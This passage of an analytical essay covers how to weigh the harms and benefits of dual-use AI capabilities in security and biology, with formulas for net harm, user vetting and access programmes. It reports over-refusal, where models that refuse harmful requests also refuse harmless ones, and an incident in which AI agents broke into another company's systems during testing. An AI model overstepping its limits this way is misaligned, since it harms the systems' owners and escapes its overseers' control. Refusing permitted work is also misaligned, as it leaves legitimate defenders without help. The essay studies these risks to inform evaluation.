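Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. The problem could be worse in security, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw with a free model may prevent a great deal of harm without generating any revenue, and attackers' subscriptions also count as revenue.

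### Objections to netting

Even a perfect estimate of net harm would not show who is harmed. Suppose a model prevents $10 million of damage a year at large software companies and causes an additional $6 million of damage a year at hospitals. Its net harm is −$4 million a year, but the hospitals are worse off and the software companies are unlikely to compensate them.

Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting more than one limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits on risk to vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI evaluator could calculate net harm separately for each group, using that group's own δ, and not let a gain for one group cancel a serious loss for another. This objection seems decisive against using a single total, but it isn't a reason to ignore benefits.

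Timing is a separate problem, because a vaccine that arrives years after a pandemic does not undo it. For harm that recurs, an evaluator can build the delay into δ. Suppose attacks cause harm of 10 a year for five years, and a defence could prevent 80% of it. The defence would prevent 40 in total if it worked from the first day, but only 16 if it arrived after three years, so the delay reduces δ to 0.4 even if everyone adopts the defence.

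For a single pandemic in the second year, δ would be zero. Averaging over all possible years would give a higher number but obscure the possibility of millions of deaths before any vaccine existed.

Raman and colleagues hold that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. They would weigh benefits against risks only below that level, and they think doing so is more promising in cybersecurity than in biology, where misuse is likely to arrive before defences. Ruling out every trade-off is hard to defend, since refusing a vaccine tool can also kill people. But a hoped-for cure is less certain than a known chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse.

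A less absolute approach is to give very large harms extra weight. According to Koessler and colleagues, Dutch nuclear regulators accept a yearly probability of up to 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only up to 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. An accident 100 times as deadly therefore has to be 10,000 times less likely. Under a similar rule, an evaluator would need far more benefit to offset a small chance of a pandemic than the expected number of deaths alone would suggest.

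The third objection is that developers could manipulate the score. At δ = 0.5, model A's net harm is 5.4 − 0.5 × 5.3 = 2.75. Suppose its developer adds ten easy defensive tasks, such as recognising an out-of-date software library, each with a benefit weight of 0.5, and A passes them 95% of the time. This adds 4.75 to A's benefit and lowers its net harm to about 0.4. A is as good at attack as before, and defenders have gained nothing from the longer test.

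Measuring benefits against a baseline prevents most of this trick. If existing tools already recognise old libraries 95% of the time, the ten tasks add no benefit. Evaluators can also choose the tasks and set the total benefit weight before they test a model, so that adding tasks only splits that weight into smaller shares.

Stopping a developer from choosing a convenient δ is harder, because testing the model can't show that the value is wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps. For δ, one assessor could estimate how many reports maintainers act on and another how many customers install the repair, without either knowing which answer would get the model released.

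Koessler and colleagues also think regulators should always consider benefits when they decide how much risk to accept, but that a company that exceeds the limit shouldn't be able to use benefits as an excuse. This seems a sensible compromise, because society still accepts more risk from more useful technologies, but companies can't invent a large benefit after seeing a bad test result.

### Reporting harm, benefit and the break-even δ

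Since people will disagree about δ, an evaluator should publish harm and benefit separately instead of only their difference. It also helps to give the break-even δ, the realised share of benefit at which the two are equal:

break-even δ = gross harm / full benefit

| | Gross harm | Full benefit | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.4 | 5.3 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 6.4 | 8.9 | 0.72 |

Model A's break-even δ is above 1, so its harm exceeds its benefit even if defenders realise all of its possible benefit. Model B does more good than harm only if defenders realise more than 72% of its possible benefit. The report's comparison of the two should also give 0.28, the value at which their ranking flips.

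Readers can then apply their own evidence about δ. Maintainers have repaired few of the confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, and a reader who therefore puts δ below 0.2 would conclude that both models do more harm than good and that B is worse. A reader who studies a company that installs nearly every patch could reach the opposite conclusion about B from the same table. If different people will have access to each model, the evaluator should give each model its own δ.

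B's full benefit is 3.6 higher than A's, and 3.0 of that comes from repair. Knowing how many of the models' patches defenders install would therefore help more in ranking the two models than knowing how many of the reported flaws defenders investigate.

A break-even δ is only as accurate as the weights used to calculate it. If the true benefit weights were 30% lower, model B's break-even δ would rise from 0.72 to 1.03, and no effort by defenders could offset its harm. The evaluator should therefore publish the weights and a range for the break-even δ. If the range runs from 0.5 to above 1, the evaluator can't tell whether even very diligent defenders could offset the model's harm.

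## Deciding whether the difference lies in the task or in the user

Gross, marginal and net scores all give a task one weight, regardless of who is using the model. This is reasonable for some tasks, such as getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, which is harmful almost no matter who does it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a harder case, in which a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer and someone who wants a virus to escape immunity both need the answer, and they could ask for it in exactly the same words.

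An evaluator can give a question a fixed weight if the danger depends only on the task, but if it depends on the user, the evaluator needs to know who will be able to ask the question before setting its weight.

### Weapons defined by purpose

Diplomats faced the same choice when they banned biological and chemical weapons. They defined the weapons by purpose because many dangerous substances have peaceful uses, and a list of forbidden substances would miss anything invented later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a water treatment plant to keep chlorine that would be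 a chemical weapon in a bomb.

Quantity matters because inspectors can't observe intentions. A hospital laboratory can plausibly explain having a few milligrams of a toxin, but not a tonne.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check, not what counts as a weapon. The strictest schedule includes sarin, and no country may hold more than a tonne of the chemicals on it. Phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics, is on the loosest schedule, and chlorine is on none. Evaluators could similarly use task weights to decide which requests need a closer look, and the user's purpose to decide whether an answer would do harm.

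OpenAI already defines abuse by purpose in its rules for approved security customers. It forbids dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorised scope. The same attack on the same kind of server can therefore be a paid test or a violation.

Philosophers have disagreed about what "dual use" should mean. In export control, it traditionally meant that something had both civilian and military uses. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, writing about biology in 2007, applied it to research that people could use for good or bad purposes. The difficulty is that almost anything, including a kitchen knife, can serve a bad purpose. In 2010 John Forge proposed counting an item as dual use only if there is a high enough risk that people will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will use it in an improvised one.

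Under Forge's definition, whether something is dual use depends partly on who is around and what they want. Fertiliser might qualify in a country with an active bombing campaign but not in a peaceful one. This definition supports putting the weight on the user. The argument for putting it on the task is mostly practical, since officials can check a list without judging anyone's intentions. The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use biology covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, whoever was doing the research.

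### One task, several weights

A simple formula covers both positions. Suppose the people with access to a model fall into a few kinds, such as maintainers, students and criminals. A task's weight is then

w = Σ s · d

where the sum runs over the kinds of user, s is each kind's share of everyone with access, and d is the average harm that success on the task would let such a user cause. For users who do more good than harm, d is negative.

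In an invented example, a malicious user who can find software flaws causes 5,000 units of harm, and a legitimate user prevents 1 unit. If everyone can use the model and 1 user in 1,000 is malicious,

w = 0.001 × 5,000 − 0.999 × 1 = 4.0

The weight is positive if more than 1 user in 5,001 is malicious and negative if fewer are, even though the task and the model are the same in both cases.

If a task does harm no matter who performs it, d is positive for every kind of user, so selecting users cannot make the weight negative. More often, honest users have no use for the skill, and their d is close to zero. Selecting users can then shrink the weight but rarely reverses its sign. Assigning the weight to the task is therefore a good approximation for the narrowest tasks, but a poor one for flaw-finding and most of virology.

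A model therefore has a different risk score when it is released as open weights than when access is vetted. With open weights, the developer can't choose the users, watch what they do or cut them off. Attackers also have reason to prefer such a model to one that a company monitors. If this raised the malicious share to 1 in 500, the weight in the example would rise from 4.0 to 9.0. Anyone publishing a score should therefore specify which kind of release it applies to.

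An average over users can mislead, though. Suppose a million people who never do security work join the original million users. The average weight halves, but the criminals do as much damage as before. To compare two releases, the evaluator should multiply the average weight by the number of users. For the original million users, this gives 5 million units of harm and about 1 million of benefit.

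### How much vetting changes

Suppose a million people request access, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Vetting admits 95% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones.

| | Apply | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 949,050 |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 50 |

With an imperfect check in place, about 1 admitted user in 19,000 is malicious. Harm falls from 5 million units to 250,000, while benefit falls only from 999,000 to 949,050. The weight on flaw-finding drops from 4.0 to about −0.7, so the release now does more good than harm.

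The result depends on who applies. If three quarters of the legitimate users don't apply but every malicious one does, about 1 admitted user in 4,700 is malicious, which is just enough to make the weight positive again. A tedious application process can therefore increase the share of malicious users as well as leave defenders out. The 5% is also an average. A teenager with a stolen identity card may fail nearly every time, while an intelligence agency with a front company, which could do far more damage, may usually pass.

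For a skill that could help cause a pandemic, the same vetting would achieve much less. Suppose a malicious user would cause 10 million units of expected harm rather than 5,000, and a legitimate user still prevents 1. The weight after vetting is then about +526. It would fall to zero only if the process admitted no more than about 1 in 10,500 malicious applicants while still admitting 95% of legitimate ones. A check of identity and employment is very unlikely to be that good.

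The number of people admitted also matters more when one success is enough for a catastrophe. If 1 in 19,000 users is malicious, a group of 19,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, a group of 1,000 has a 5% chance, and a group of 100 has a 0.5% chance. Most malicious users would never manage to make a weapon, but a biology programme with a hundred members still carries far less risk than one with tens of thousands.

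In cybersecurity, a company can often notice misuse, close the account and help the victim recover, and most attacks harm a limited number of people. An attack on a power grid might harm many more people and be harder to contain, so vetting users may be adequate for finding flaws in web applications but inadequate for attacks on infrastructure. In biology, vetting can also fail because someone with good credentials may still intend harm. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed almost any vetting.

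### Refusing without knowing who is asking

Most people who use a model haven't been vetted, so its refusals have to be based on the words of the request. Developers who can't separate harmful skills from useful ones inside a model face much the same problem when they try to make it refuse only harmful requests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares 134 models on tests that reward refusing harmful requests and on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the harmful-request tests, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

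A single average hides this because five of the eight benchmarks in the study test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard directly rewards answering benign ones. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 90% of benign ones would average 65% over those six benchmarks. If its developer made it refuse more of everything, so that it refused 95% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of benign ones, its average would rise to 89%. If the two behaviours had equal weight, its score would rise by only 2.5 points.

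One pair of benchmarks doesn't show the trade-off. One of them, AdvBench, consists mostly of blatantly harmful requests, so the result could mean that models can refuse the worst tasks with little effect on anyone else. But both benchmarks detect refusals by searching for set phrases, and their results may agree partly for that reason.

The correlations describe differences between models, so a developer may still be able to improve both behaviours. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. But better judgement can't help when a vaccine developer and an attacker send the same words. A model can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, though an attacker can easily invent a job and a laboratory.

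Wybitul therefore proposes giving the system information that is harder to fake:

1. Experts sort sensitive topics into categories by risk.
2. For each category, the developer chooses a check that users must pass.
3. A classifier works out which category the model's answer belongs to as the model writes it.
4. If the user hasn't passed the check, the system refuses and explains which check is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system may answer but keep a record for review.

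For example, a protocol for editing genes might require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per user, while the question about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. BioTIER applies the same idea to its middle set, which models should answer only for verified researchers.

The proposal would also make it harder to split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A model may refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it avoids immune detection, yet answer a dozen ordinary questions that together provide most of the same information. If those questions required a certificate, users could no longer get that information through clever wording alone.

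Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. This is a good argument that the system would be manageable for a company, but a weaker argument that it would be manageable for users, because nearly all of those queries come from people who work on or study pathogens, and close to 100% of their queries could be affected. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, and a system that ties names to questions could expose what researchers are working on.

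Wybitul also argues that verification is a pure gain for requests that a model would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users get a new option and strict checks would deter nearly all adversaries. But in the screening example, 50 malicious users get answers that the model would previously have refused to give them. The gain to everyone else is probably worth this for flaw-finding, although a flat refusal may still be better for the most dangerous biology. No experiments support the proposal, and it can't work for a model that people run on their own computers.

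### Access programmes in security

Refusals have caused more problems for security companies than for most others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. AI developers have responded with differential access.

Proposals for differential access usually match each level of capability to a policy. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, offer riskier ones to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a few. Under the strictest policy, only the model's owner would use it, running simulated attacks on outsiders' systems and giving them the results. These proposals also favour defenders that many people depend on and that can keep a powerful model secure.

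Anthropic's Glasswing followed this pattern. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

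Choosing partners this way lowers the malicious share in the formula. It also greatly raises the benefit per user, because one repair by such a partner protects millions of customers. But each organisation can have many users. If 200 organisations each let 100 employees use the model, 20,000 people have it, and at the rate in the screening example, about one of them would be malicious.

Careful selection also helps less as a programme grows. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and nobody can choose that many users as carefully as the first 50. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 broadly but blocked dual-use security work, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more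 defenders*. In October, the company moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its general models still block most security work.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for work such as penetration testing and exploit development. What a customer gets depends on the model:

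| Access | GPT-6 Sol | Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | With separate approval |

Access can greatly change what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results on requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for Red customers, completed 95.0%. On a suite of these requests, the Red model would score about 60 times as high as the public model, although far fewer people can use it. An evaluator has to pair each success rate with the users who would get it, because combining the Red success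 rate with the public's share of criminals would describe a public release of the Red model, which never happened.

The same figures show that Blue access barely changes the most attack-like work. This is probably sensible, because developers need little of that work to repair their own code.

OpenAI says it checks customers' identities, requires legal statements, restricts what customers may do and monitors them. Individuals also need a physical security key, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over a vetted person's account. The company considers how much an applicant could improve other people's security, so it selects for benefit as well as good intentions.

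GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, has the tightest access restrictions. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. Such exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. Shao adds that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without security restrictions.

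### The case for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks these programmes are too restrictive. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it. He says skilled attackers gain relatively little from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation. Other attackers can use open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones, and retrain them to be more useful for attack. He also expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams would spot and block them. He would therefore make the best closed models widely available for security work, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

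If Saxe is right that attackers avoid monitored services, the malicious share on those services is very small, and the formula supports his conclusion for much of security. But attackers may avoid them partly because the models refuse to help, and wide release would remove that reason. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out beginners. RAND's agent solved hacking challenges with instructions that needed no real security knowledge, so the people who gain most could be those who previously couldn't attack anyone.

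Saxe is surely right that it matters who adopts the tools and how fast, but this is less reassuring than he suggests, since many hospitals and small companies are slow even to install updates. He also wrote in July that AI had caused no sudden crisis in security. That was true of the models then in use, but it is weak evidence about Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, which came out later.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He concedes that attackers would benefit, but thinks it would be much worse if Chinese-controlled models ended up running commands on servers throughout the democratic world. Avoiding that outcome would benefit a whole society rather than a particular user, so a formula that sums over users leaves it out. The decision should account for this benefit, but Saxe estimates neither the benefit nor the harm, so his confidence that the benefit is dramatically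 larger seems premature.

Another complaint is that vetting favours large companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is practical, but points out that those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Independent maintainers could be targeted with automated tools they can't use themselves.

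The companies have several replies. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the programme as help for maintainers and notes that Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which requires only a paid plan, an identity check and a security key.

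These replies answer part of the complaint. An individual can't apply for Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on Astra, so an independent maintainer still has weaker tools than a large vendor. Free scans may add to the problem, since many maintainers already have more reports than they can check. For them, paying people to review reports and write repairs would probably help more than access to a model that builds exploits. In the formula, the loss from excluding maintainers is greatest when their software is widely used, because a maintainer who could repair it would prevent far more harm than an average user.

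### When the model acts on its own

All of this assumes that someone asks for the harmful act. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own testing, so vetting customers could not have prevented it.

The expected harm from such behaviour is

N · q · h

where N is the number of times people run the model, q is the chance that it does something harmful in a run without being asked, and h is the harm when it does. If q is one in a million and customers run the model 10 million times, there will be about ten incidents, however honest the customers are.

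Vetted access lowers N but may raise the other two. Training a model to refuse less removes one thing that might stop it, and defenders often let it work inside the networks they want to protect. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its users don't want. It advises customers to keep agents that use these models away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and encourages them to use an automatic reviewer that can block destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

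For this kind of harm, a gross harm weight should again apply to the task, because a maintainer's good intentions don't make an unauthorised intrusion any less harmful. Evaluators have to multiply that weight by both how often the model attempts the act unprompted and how often it succeeds. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's greater skill made each incident three times as harmful, its expected harm would be about 50% higher than Sol's.

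Evaluators can measure both how often a model ignores limits on what it may attack and how much damage it could do when it does. To measure the first, they could ask the model to test one server in a simulated network, provide an easier route through a second server that the instructions forbid it to touch, and count how often it takes that route. To measure the second, they could permit the same attack and measure the damage.
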